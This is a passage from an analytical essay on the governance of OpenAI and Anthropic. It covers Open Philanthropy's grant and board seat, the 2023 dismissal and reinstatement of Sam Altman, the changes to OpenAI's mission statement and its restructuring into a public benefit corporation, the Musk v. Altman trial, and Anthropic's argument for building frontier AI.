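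Open Philanthropy also disclosed that the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy based its ranking of OpenAI and DeepMind largely on its technical advisers' views and consulted its advisers again about the grant, but it did not name those it had asked or mention whether Amodei and Christiano stood aside. Elsewhere it counted "informal relationships" between its staff and OpenAI's as an advantage, because they would help the organisations communicate. Karnofsky later married Daniela Amodei, and she and her brother left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic.

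### Whether OpenAI gained money or a reputation

Some people thought $30 million was a bargain for a seat on OpenAI's board, since it was only 3% of the billion dollars pledged to the organisation. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the blogger Ben Hoffman (2017) argued the opposite. If the sum was trivial to OpenAI, he reasoned, then OpenAI must have wanted something else, and the obvious candidate was endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, so someone deciding how to help with AI safety would naturally read it as a recommendation.

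In the comments, a reader writing as Aceso Under Glass objected, asking for evidence that OpenAI needed anyone's approval when it already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted. Ben Hoffman replied that he was less worried about people who had already thought about AI safety than about those who would be choosing where to put their resources a year later. Another commenter pointed out that the billion dollars was in pledges rather than cash.

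That commenter was right. Tax filings show that the charity received no more than $133.2 million from its founding through 2021, according to CCStartup's summary of a TechCrunch investigation. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was therefore at least 22% of the charity's income over those years, rather than 3%. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in* (2023) found no record of any money from Thiel.

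It also came at a useful time. In late 2017 OpenAI's leaders were discussing a for-profit company with Musk, who wanted to hold majority equity, control the board initially and be chief executive. OpenAI says that he withheld his funding during the talks and that Reid Hoffman covered salaries. In 2018 OpenAI tried to raise $100 million and got slightly less than half, according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026).

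These figures undermine Ben Hoffman's premise that the money was a token. But he had also written that if the grant was large enough to matter, Open Philanthropy had helped to expand an organisation that he believed was increasing the danger. His prediction about endorsement is harder to assess. The new donors that OpenAI announced in February 2018 included Jaan Tallinn, an early DeepMind investor. Another major donor that year was Alameda Research, the trading firm of Sam Bankman-Fried, then a rising figure in effective altruism and later convicted of fraud. Both donations fit the prediction, but the donors might have given without the endorsement.

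Karnofsky defended the grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2023. He accepted that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare and is, other things being equal, bad. But he thought OpenAI cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place, and he rejected the idea that it was clearly a negative force. He also argued that people should judge the grant separately from the company, because much of the grant's purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

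Other defenders add that OpenAI would have survived without the grant and would have turned to investors sooner. Nobody can test that claim. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership made concrete differences to OpenAI's activities, which is the right test, but outsiders have learned very little about what Karnofsky changed. Without that information, his defence shows that the grant was a reasonable risk given what he believed in 2017, but not whether it succeeded.

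### The board of six

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, but people from the same circles remained on it. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had joined in November 2018. She testified in 2026 that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about a nonprofit "structured to resist pressure from investors", The Mendocino Voice reported. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, joined in 2021.

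Investor pressure had grown by then. OpenAI had created a profit-making arm under the charity's control in 2019, and Microsoft had invested $13 billion in it by November 2023. The charity's board still governed the whole organisation, and its independent directors held no equity. After Reid Hoffman left the board in March 2023, it had three employees (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and three independent directors (Toner, McCauley and Quora co-founder Adam D'Angelo), according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*.

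In September 2023 OpenAI stated that "none of our board members are effective altruists", a claim that was hard to defend for Toner and McCauley. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, which also funded her research centre at Georgetown. McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, one of effective altruism's central organisations, and William MacAskill had named her among the movement's "senior figures". Both were directors of the Centre for the Governance of AI, another group in the same network. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) reported these ties alongside OpenAI's statement.

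Semafor also counted D'Angelo among the directors with "deep ties" to effective altruism, because he had worked with Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company. It described Sutskever's views on AI as broadly sympathetic to the movement. Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* disputes both points. It reports that none of the long-standing effective altruists asked about D'Angelo considered him one of them, and it points out that Alan Turing also worried about superintelligent machines without belonging to any such movement. If Obsolete is right, only two of the six directors had ties to the movement, too few to dismiss anyone.

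### Five days in November

The board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 and removed Brockman as its chairman. In its statement (OpenAI, 2023), the board said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors in carrying out their responsibilities, but it gave no examples of when he had not been candid. The directors added that they remained committed to the mission and that it was their job to preserve the principles of the Charter.

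The directors had misjudged how people would respond. Sutskever, who voted for the dismissal, later said he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. Nearly all the employees threatened to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors stepped down. Many had money at stake as well as loyalties. Obsolete noted that the dismissal had derailed a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion.

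Sutskever testified about the directors' side of that weekend in October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner answered that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. The Charter supports her remark to some extent, because the mission was that AGI should benefit everyone, whoever built it, and the text didn't make OpenAI's survival a goal in itself. Sutskever could imagine circumstances in which she would be right, but thought she was definitely wrong about that weekend.

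The directors also considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company. Sutskever did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made contact first. He remembered a call on which Dario and Daniela Amodei were enthusiastic but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, and recalled Toner as the most supportive director. The plan partly resembled the Charter's promise to help a safety-conscious rival, although Anthropic was far from meeting the Charter's trigger, which was that the rival be likely to build AGI within two years.

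By 21 November the board had agreed to reinstate Altman. Sutskever had already signed a letter calling for Altman's return, and testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. Jaan Tallinn, who had given money to all three companies, told Semafor that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes", and that the world should not rely on them.

### Ideology or candour

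Many commentators blamed effective altruism for Altman's firing. The Daily Beast did so in *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco*. Semafor argued, with more restraint, that the movement's insularity and lack of practical experience had led to a botched decision. Two years later, OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever along similar lines. She had him confirm, as far as he knew, that Toner was linked to Open Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy to Karnofsky, and Karnofsky, through his wife, to the Amodeis and Anthropic.

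Those links go back to the household that Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017. Together with the merger talks, they show where some directors looked for help after removing Altman. They are much weaker evidence of why the board removed him, because the case against him came mainly from inside the company.

Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. He testified that he waited until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened only after several directors left for other reasons. Independent directors, probably including D'Angelo, then asked him for evidence. He used a form of disappearing email to send them a 52-page memo, which began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever was not acting as Toner's ally. In October 2023 she published an article that criticised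 OpenAI and, as he remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported it.

The memo had serious weaknesses. Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever did not check her accounts with the others she mentioned. One item was Murati's claim that Altman had misrepresented a colleague's opinion on whether GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI released that November, needed an internal safety review. Sutskever later admitted that he did not know whether the review had taken place, and that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

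Testimony in 2026 supplied some of what the memo lacked. Murati herself told the court that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). McCauley described lies, resistance to oversight and repeated crises. Toner cited no single cause but "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his attitude to the board, Ortutay and O'Brien reported. She had given examples two years earlier in a podcast interview, transcribed in *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member): We learned about ChatGPT*. She said the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund.

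Altman denied the central charge, telling the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Most of the witnesses against him also had some reason to justify what they had done, but their interests differed. Toner and McCauley had lost their seats. Sutskever had started a rival company but still held a stake in OpenAI, which could lose value if he discredited its chief executive. Murati has no known role in effective altruism and had briefly replaced Altman before he returned. Their agreement about his candour is therefore better evidence than any one account.

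An outside review by the law firm WilmerHale had reached a similar view of the cause. The firm interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents for a committee of the new board. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" and that the directors had moved too fast, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond. OpenAI did not release the full report, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, and the new directors owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back.

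Bret Taylor, the new chairman, cited the finding on safety when he responded to Toner's podcast interview, according to Slashdot's *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter*. But a board can have a safety problem without believing that any product is dangerous. OpenAI's directors had no staff of inspectors, and could protect the mission only if the chief executive told them the truth about launches, reviews and his own interests. Toner's complaints included inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever also linked Altman's conduct to safety, testifying that it was "not conducive to any grand goal" and counting building AGI safely among such goals, according to a report carried by the radio station 97.9 WEVE.

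On this evidence, distrust of Altman explains the dismissal better than effective altruism does. The movement's ideas may help explain why, after it, directors who put the mission above the company were briefly willing to see it merge with a rival or collapse. The board's inexperience also did a good deal of damage. Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the board was "inexperienced" in "board matters", and the directors had not prepared the staff or Microsoft for their decision.

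Open Philanthropy had wanted a say in OpenAI's governance when it mattered most. In 2023 two people from its network had votes at such a moment, and WilmerHale's review confirmed their legal authority to dismiss Altman. They lost because the employees could leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo stayed on, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for AGI at OpenAI until 2024, testified that she worried about the replacements because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

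## OpenAI's rewritten mission statement, new structure and trial

The board that took over after November 2023 needed far more money than OpenAI's founders had expected to raise. On 28 October 2025, it finished converting OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation (PBC). Three weeks later, Altman signed a tax return that shortened the charity's mission to one sentence and left out safety. Critics saw the two changes as proof that OpenAI had put profit first. The wording of the old returns partly supports this charge, but the legal terms of the conversion complicate it.

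### Nine years of tax returns

American charities describe their mission each year on a public tax form. Willison (2026) collected OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*. He points out that these descriptions carry some legal weight, because the tax authority can use them to judge whether a charity still deserves its exemption. But a state attorney general enforces the purpose stated in the charity's founding documents, which OpenAI can't change by editing the form.

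| Tax years | OpenAI's aim | Safety | Open sharing of plans | Benefits spread widely and evenly | Free of the need for financial return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | Advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit "humanity as a whole" | Help the world build "safe AI technology" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2018–19 | Same | Same | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2020 | Same, without "as a whole" | Same | No | Yes | Yes |
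| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity | Develop and "responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2022–23 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Same as 2021, plus "safely" | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | None | No | No | No |

OpenAI first removed the commitment to openness from its mission statement. The promise to "openly share our plans and capabilities" is missing from its 2018 tax return, which Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* reproduces. OpenAI usually signs its returns in the November after the tax year ends, so this one dates from November 2019, when the for-profit company already existed. OpenAI had already said publicly in its 2018 Charter that it would publish less.

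The 2021 revision got less attention but changed more. OpenAI had previously said it wanted to help the world build safe AI, and now it said it would develop and deploy the technology itself. It also stopped describing its work as "most likely to benefit" humanity and wrote that its AI "benefits humanity". OpenAI already had a product by then, since it had given selected developers access to its GPT-3 language model in 2020.

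The word "safely" first appears in OpenAI's mission statement in its tax return for 2022, and OpenAI repeated it for 2023. It isn't in the mission line of OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020, or in the 2021 text that Intellispect reproduces. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported in Fortune that the word had been in every earlier filing, but the article's own year-by-year list matches the returns. The list also contains six different wordings, which makes five changes rather than the six in the headline.

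This correction doesn't help OpenAI much, because "safe AI technology" had been in every return since the first. The 2024 revision removed the last reference to safety from the mission line, along with the promise to spread the benefits widely and the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

### Ebrahim's objection and OpenAI's explanation

Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed the change while reading the 2024 return. He argued that the deletions "explicitly signal" that OpenAI puts profits above the safety of its products. He added that if neither the charity nor the company mentions safety in its mission, it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety.

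Gioino's article quotes OpenAI as saying that it had "rephrased" its mission and that the words had changed "to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity". The passage comes from a post that OpenAI (2024) published in December 2024, eleven months before Altman signed the return, so it wasn't a reply to Ebrahim. The post describes a rewording that OpenAI dates to 2019, and the 2018 Charter had already given the mission in almost the same words. OpenAI had therefore used the sentence on the 2024 form in public for years while giving the tax authority a longer version.

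This makes the deletion weaker evidence of a change of heart than Ebrahim suggests. A few lines below the mission, where OpenAI reports on its new Safety and Security Committee, the same return describes the importance of building AI that "safely benefits humanity". If OpenAI had been trying to remove the word throughout, it would probably have removed it there too. But OpenAI's 2024 post paired the short mission with a plan to achieve it "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI", and the return's mission line left out that plan. OpenAI hasn't explained why it added "safely" for two years and then removed it.

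It is easier to interpret why OpenAI removed the phrase about financial return. In the December 2024 post, OpenAI complained that its existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests" of the people who would finance the mission, and it wanted one that did. Once directors had to weigh shareholders' interests, OpenAI could no longer truthfully describe itself as unconstrained by the need for a return.

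### The capped-profit company of 2019

OpenAI began as a charity funded by donations and, by its own count, received $137 million in cash. In 2019 it estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion, which no donor was likely to give, and created a company that could take investment.

The charity controlled this company through a small firm it owned, OpenAI GP, which was the general partner (the partner with the power to manage) of the partnership that ran the business. Investors could share in the profits but could not choose the charity's directors. According to the 2022 return, the partnership agreement had to give the charitable purpose priority over maximising profits.

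OpenAI also capped investors' profits, and anything above the cap would go to the charity. Ebrahim gives Microsoft's cap as 100 times its initial $1 billion. If that had been the only investment, Microsoft would have received all of an $80 billion payout, but only $100 billion of a $500 billion payout, with the other $400 billion going to the charity. The cap would cost investors money only if OpenAI succeeded on a scale that almost no company ever has, but OpenAI expected AGI to bring success on that scale. Most of the wealth would then belong to the charity, which had a duty to benefit humanity.

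The charity shrank as the business grew. It reported 113 employees in its return for 2018 and had one in 2024. In 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, the charity received $1,611 in contributions. Its directors supervised one of the world's most important technology companies, but nearly all the staff, money and expertise were in that company.

### A plan to remove the charity from control

In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. Ebrahim reports that the money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company with no cap on profits. In a December 2024 post, OpenAI said it planned to make this change by turning its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The charity would receive shares and hire staff to work on health care, education and science.

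Under that plan, the charity would have been wealthy but would no longer have controlled the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) confirms that OpenAI first proposed to end the charity's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had authority over the plan because OpenAI is a Delaware charity, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had authority because OpenAI operates in his state. Their offices reviewed the plan for about a year, and Delaware hired its own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine it.

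The final version left the charity in control, which was the most important part of the arrangement. OpenAI had proposed giving up that control ten months before completing the restructuring. This makes it more likely that outside pressure preserved it, though OpenAI might have chosen to keep it anyway. OpenAI now describes the result as "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry".

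### Who owns OpenAI and who appoints its directors

The charity is now called the OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the company at closing, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held 47%. OpenAI valued the Foundation's share at about $130 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company.

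The Foundation holds 26% of the company's value, but it alone appoints every member of the company's board and can replace them at any time. Microsoft owns slightly more of the company but can't appoint anyone. Ebrahim writes that the Foundation's board has in effect "given up nearly three-quarters of its control", and Gioino repeats this as a loss of 74% control. Both treat the Foundation's share of the company's value as its share of the votes that choose directors. Ebrahim's claim is hard to defend, since he lists the Foundation's power to appoint directors later in the same article.

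What the charity did give up was its claim on extreme success. All shareholders now hold ordinary stock with no cap. In the simplified example, a payout of $80 billion would bring the Foundation about $21 billion instead of nothing, while a payout of $500 billion would bring it $130 billion instead of $400 billion. The old terms become better for the charity once the total payout, *P*, satisfies

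*P* − 100 > 0.26 × *P*

or above about $135 billion. OpenAI had taken far more than $1 billion from investors, so the real crossing point was much higher, and it depends on caps that differed between investors.

The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to acquire more shares later on set terms, which restores part of its lost claim. It will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If the number of shares stayed the same, the company would then be worth over $5 trillion. OpenAI expects the warrant and the shares together to make the Foundation the largest single long-term beneficiary of its success, but has not published how many shares the warrant would bring.

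The Foundation has also gained money it can spend before AGI arrives. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced an initial $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning practical defences against AI risks. The charity spent less than $8 million in 2024. People who care mainly about present benefits could reasonably prefer the new arrangement, although the profit cap made more sense for someone who took OpenAI's predictions about AGI literally.

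### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general of California and Delaware each agreed, on certain conditions, not to oppose the conversion, but neither formally approved it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October, records California's conditions, and a Statement of No Objection records Delaware's. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions in the two documents.

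Several of OpenAI's commitments protect the Foundation's position. According to the law-firm summary on Mondaq, OpenAI must keep the Foundation's exclusive right to appoint and remove the company's directors, give the company the same mission as the Foundation, let the Foundation use its research and technology, and notify Delaware before major changes in governance. OpenAI also promised to stay in California, KPBS (2025) reported, which keeps it within the jurisdiction of that state's attorney general.

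Not For Private Gain considers the most important term to be one that requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. Suppose OpenAI's tests suggested that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, but holding it back for six months would cost $10 billion in sales. An ordinary PBC's directors could count the lost sales as a reason to release the model, but OpenAI's directors could not.

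Ebrahim's point about the missing word "safely" matters more here because the directors must consult the short mission. "Benefits all of humanity" surely rules out a catastrophe, but it doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable for a benefit. Directors who want to release the model could argue, without mentioning sales, that millions of people would benefit from having it sooner. Including "safely" in the mission would have made that argument harder. Jennings described OpenAI as having a "public safety mission", which suggests how Delaware would read the mission statement, but no court has interpreted it.

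The Safety and Security Committee decides whether the rule has any practical effect. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the committee, which belongs to the Foundation's board. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), it can stop the release of a new product. That is a stronger power than any that DeepMind's founders obtained from Google, and it covers present products as well as AGI.

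The overlap between the two boards weakens the Foundation's oversight of the company. At the time of the conversion, the Foundation had eight directors, including Altman, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. A second director was to leave the company's board within a year. Ebrahim asks how directors can oversee themselves. This is a better objection than the one about the 26% stake, because the same people have to promote the company's growth in one role and be ready to dismiss its board in the other. OpenAI argues that shared directors avoid "fragmented governance". KPBS reported that the company did not respond to a request for details of how it would protect the Foundation's independence.

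Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Inquirer that the charity's control is "illusory", because there was no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit". He overlooks the board's attempt to do so in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive. But that attempt supports his conclusion, since the board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive and the dismissal still did not last. The conversion has not reduced the influence of staff and investors, who now own nearly three-quarters of the company and on whom it depends.

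Ebrahim prefers older arrangements, such as the one used for the Californian health insurer Health Net. When it became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators made it transfer 80% of its equity to a separate foundation, which gave the foundation majority control. A coalition of Californian nonprofits wanted Bonta to go further and move all of OpenAI's charitable assets to an independent body. Either plan would have separated the charity's directors from the company's. But an independent charity might have known less about the technology, and OpenAI's investors would have had reason to resist giving up 80% of the equity.

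If OpenAI breaks the terms, the two attorneys general can act. Members of the public still can't.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, a donor who had left OpenAI's board in February 2018, first sued in 2024 to enforce the founding promises. He accused Altman and Brockman of taking his money for a charity and then using that charity to build a business that enriched them and Microsoft. OpenAI says he gave under $46 million, less than a third of its cash donations. It answered that Musk had himself wanted a for-profit company, provided he controlled it, and that he was now attacking a competitor of his own AI company, xAI. The case went to trial in Oakland in April and May 2026.

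The lawsuit revealed private papers from OpenAI's early years, which are better evidence of the founders' motives than their announcements. In January 2016, a month after the launch, Sutskever wrote to Musk and others that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. He said "open" meant that everyone should benefit from the technology, not that OpenAI would share the science. Musk agreed in a one-word reply. OpenAI's first tax returns promised to share plans and capabilities, so they described a policy that its leaders already expected to abandon.

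Other papers date from the 2017 talks about a for-profit company. Sutskever wrote to Musk that the founders had started OpenAI partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that the terms Musk wanted could give him one. In the same email he asked Altman whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it fitted his political goals. In notes from that autumn, Brockman wondered what would take him to a personal fortune of $1 billion. He also worried that if the founders said they were committed to the nonprofit and then created a for-profit company three months later, that would have been a lie.

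Musk's side could use Brockman's notes to argue that the founders had hidden their intentions from a donor, while OpenAI's side could use the same talks to show that Musk objected to losing control, not to profit. Both readings have some support. The founders argued about who might control AGI in emails they had no plans to publish, so the papers don't support the cynical view that they invented the danger to impress the public. But the papers also show that concern for humanity was mixed with ambition and money from the start, and that each founder distrusted the others with the power he hoped to keep from Google.

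The jury found that Musk had sued too late, without deciding which side was right, and the judge dismissed his claims. The deadline for such lawsuits generally runs from when the plaintiff knew, or should have known, about the harm. OpenAI had announced its for-profit company in 2019 and named it in its public tax returns, so Musk would have struggled to argue that he couldn't have found out in time.

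So although the verdict ended the claims against OpenAI, it did not clear the company of betraying its mission. Bonta and Jennings did not rule on the past either, since their agreements concern what OpenAI must do from now on. The trial also shows that a donor's lawsuit gives a charitable mission little protection. The donor with the most money and the strongest motive to sue was also a commercial rival, and by the time the case reached a jury, OpenAI had been a business for seven years.

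### A stock market listing, postponed

In June 2026, a month after the trial, Altman published a post about distributing AI widely. The idea dates from OpenAI's 2015 launch, and some version of it appeared in every tax return until OpenAI cut its mission statement to one sentence. Wide distribution also benefits a company that sells access to its models, so the post is weak evidence of what OpenAI would give up for its mission.

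OpenAI had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing. A confidential filing lets a company prepare to list without publishing its accounts, and drop the plan without much embarrassment. Axios reported that Altman decided in September not to list OpenAI that year and gave safety as the reason.

The reason is plausible. Ebrahim had warned that a listing would increase the pressure to make money for shareholders, and a company that expects difficult decisions about dangerous models might want to make them without a daily share price. Waiting also has a downside, because investors and employees find it harder to sell their shares. But OpenAI had other ways to raise money. SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months after the conversion, and in early 2026 OpenAI was discussing up to $90 billion more with SoftBank, Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft. A delay also gives up much less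 than a promise never to list would. Companies postpone listings for many commercial reasons, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

Staying private has a drawback for the mission as well. Investors in a private PBC can sue over its public purpose only if they hold at least 2% of its shares, which were worth about $10 billion at OpenAI's October 2025 valuation. If the company were listed, they would need only $2 million worth of shares.

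## Anthropic's argument for building what it fears

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the following year with his sister Daniela and several colleagues who had also left. Many press accounts explained the split as a protest against OpenAI's commercial turn and its deal with Microsoft. Amodei rejected this explanation in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, pointing out that he had helped to build and commercialise GPT-3. He said he disagreed with how OpenAI's leaders went about building and commercialising AI, and thought it more productive to pursue his own vision with people he trusted than to keep arguing with someone else's.

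Ilya Sutskever's memo to OpenAI's board suggests there was also a contest for power. In 2025 a lawyer questioned him about a passage in the memo on Amodei's wish to run all of OpenAI's research and have Greg Brockman fired. Sutskever testified that he had faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. Both accounts could be true, since someone who distrusts the people in charge of a dangerous technology has a reason to want to control it.

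### Five premises

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the company's longest early explanation of why people who fear AI should build it. Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants its Claude models to think and behave, makes the case more briefly, and Amodei has added to it in public statements. The argument has five premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming, whether or not Anthropic builds it.
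2. It is better to have careful developers at the frontier than to leave it to careless ones.
3. Research on making powerful AI safe needs the most powerful models.
4. Selling those models pays for the research and keeps the company at the frontier.
5. A careful company at the frontier can push its rivals to adopt safer practices, which Amodei calls a "race to the top".

None of the argument's premises depends on the far future. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that AI might start to transform society "perhaps in the coming decade" and that the results could be catastrophic, which is a reason for people alive today to worry. Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet" in a passage that the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quoted. It could lose that bet if, for example, the leading companies could agree to stop, or if Anthropic turned out to be no more careful than the others. In either case,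 it would have added one more competitor to a dangerous race.

### Whether AI is coming regardless

Anthropic's confidence that AI would improve quickly came largely from its founders' own research. At OpenAI in 2019, several of them worked out how a language model's performance depends on the computation used to train it. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, led the resulting paper. Its main estimate was that each tenfold increase in computation cut a model's error in predicting text by about 11%. Anthropic says the computation used to train the largest models was already growing about tenfold a year, so anyone could project further improvement. The same team then led the training of GPT-3.

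Critics say Anthropic's founders helped start the race they now call inevitable. Investors learned from the founders' scaling research that spending more would reliably produce better models, and GPT-3 confirmed this for rival developers. Anthropic can't easily dispute the founders' part in this, because it presents both the research and GPT-3 as its team's credentials.

But the founders could not necessarily have ended the race they helped to start. By 2021 the method was public, and Google and OpenAI would have gone on using it even if Amodei had retired. The charge casts more doubt on the founders' judgement than on the premise. If people who worried about AI hastened it once, they could do so again, for reasons that seem just as good to them at the time.

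The premise also doesn't specify when powerful AI will arrive. Anthropic wrote that it might prefer the transition to take centuries, but that it had to prepare for the outcomes it expected, not those it hoped for. That treats the speed of progress as something no company can change, a view that became harder to defend in 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. Amodei's announcement said "we must slow the pace" of improvement, as quoted in *Hey Dario* (2026),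 a hostile editorial in the Washington Free Beacon.

Someone may well build powerful AI, but if four companies can slow down together, how soon it arrives is partly their choice. They do not control every developer, though. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched its own Mythos models at exploiting security flaws.

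### Whether Anthropic is the careful one

Anthropic's place at the frontier helps only if it stays more careful than the developers it competes with. In his notes, *Anthropic*, Andy Matuschak finds the 2023 essay unpersuasive because it doesn't discuss anybody's incentives. He writes that founders, funders and employees would all gain from going faster, so a claim that they will resist doing so needs a long justification.

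The best early evidence of Anthropic's restraint is that it held back the first version of Claude. It trained the model in the spring of 2022, more than six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and used it for safety research instead of launching it. It began to deploy Claude only after the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. By waiting, Anthropic gave up the chance to launch the first famous chatbot, and may have lost a great deal of revenue. It also said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress.

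Several early investors, employees and others who talked to Anthropic's leaders understood this restraint as a lasting policy of studying frontier models but releasing only second-best ones. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its rivals' best models. Critics within effective altruism accused the company of breaking its word without admitting that it had changed its policy.

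Anthropic's published wording was more guarded than what these people remember. In 2023 the company promised only "to be thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", and it warned that too much caution would leave safety-minded researchers studying outdated systems. Any firmer assurance from its leaders would have been private and unenforceable, but it would still matter because people may have relied on it when they invested or took jobs. In October 2026 Amodei wrote that a race to the top works far better when the careful company is at the frontier, and called this a lesson he had "learned repeatedly". That sounds more like a change of mind than a plan he had hidden from the start, but Anthropic could still have announced the change.

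In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the business analyst Ben Thompson (2026) argues that Anthropic's belief in its commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively, and even to challenge the US government. This objection doesn't assume that Anthropic is dishonest. Thompson's example is the release of the Mythos models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced one that it considered too dangerous to offer to the public. Two months later it released Fable, a version with guardrails, and someone soon found a way past them. The government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, and the company protested that the flaw was minor and that other public models could do the same things.

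Thompson partly sympathises with cynics who ask why a company would release such a model and then fight a government that tried to restrict it, but he finds the actions easy to understand. Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars building models that cheaper, mostly Chinese rivals soon imitate, so they need a way to keep their users over the long term. He thinks Anthropic is unusual only in how it justifies ordinary commercial behaviour.

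If Anthropic's leaders believe the world is safer with the company in front, they can conclude that anything that keeps it in front makes the world safer, and may never notice a conflict between safety and revenue. Thompson already assumes they are sincere, so proof of their sincerity doesn't answer him. Cases in which Anthropic gave up money or position it could have kept would count against his argument, as would rules that would make it do so in future.

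### Research that needs large models

In 2023 Anthropic gave four reasons why safety researchers need frontier models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One of these is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Researchers also need to see how their methods behave as models grow. And if future models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to produce convincing proof.

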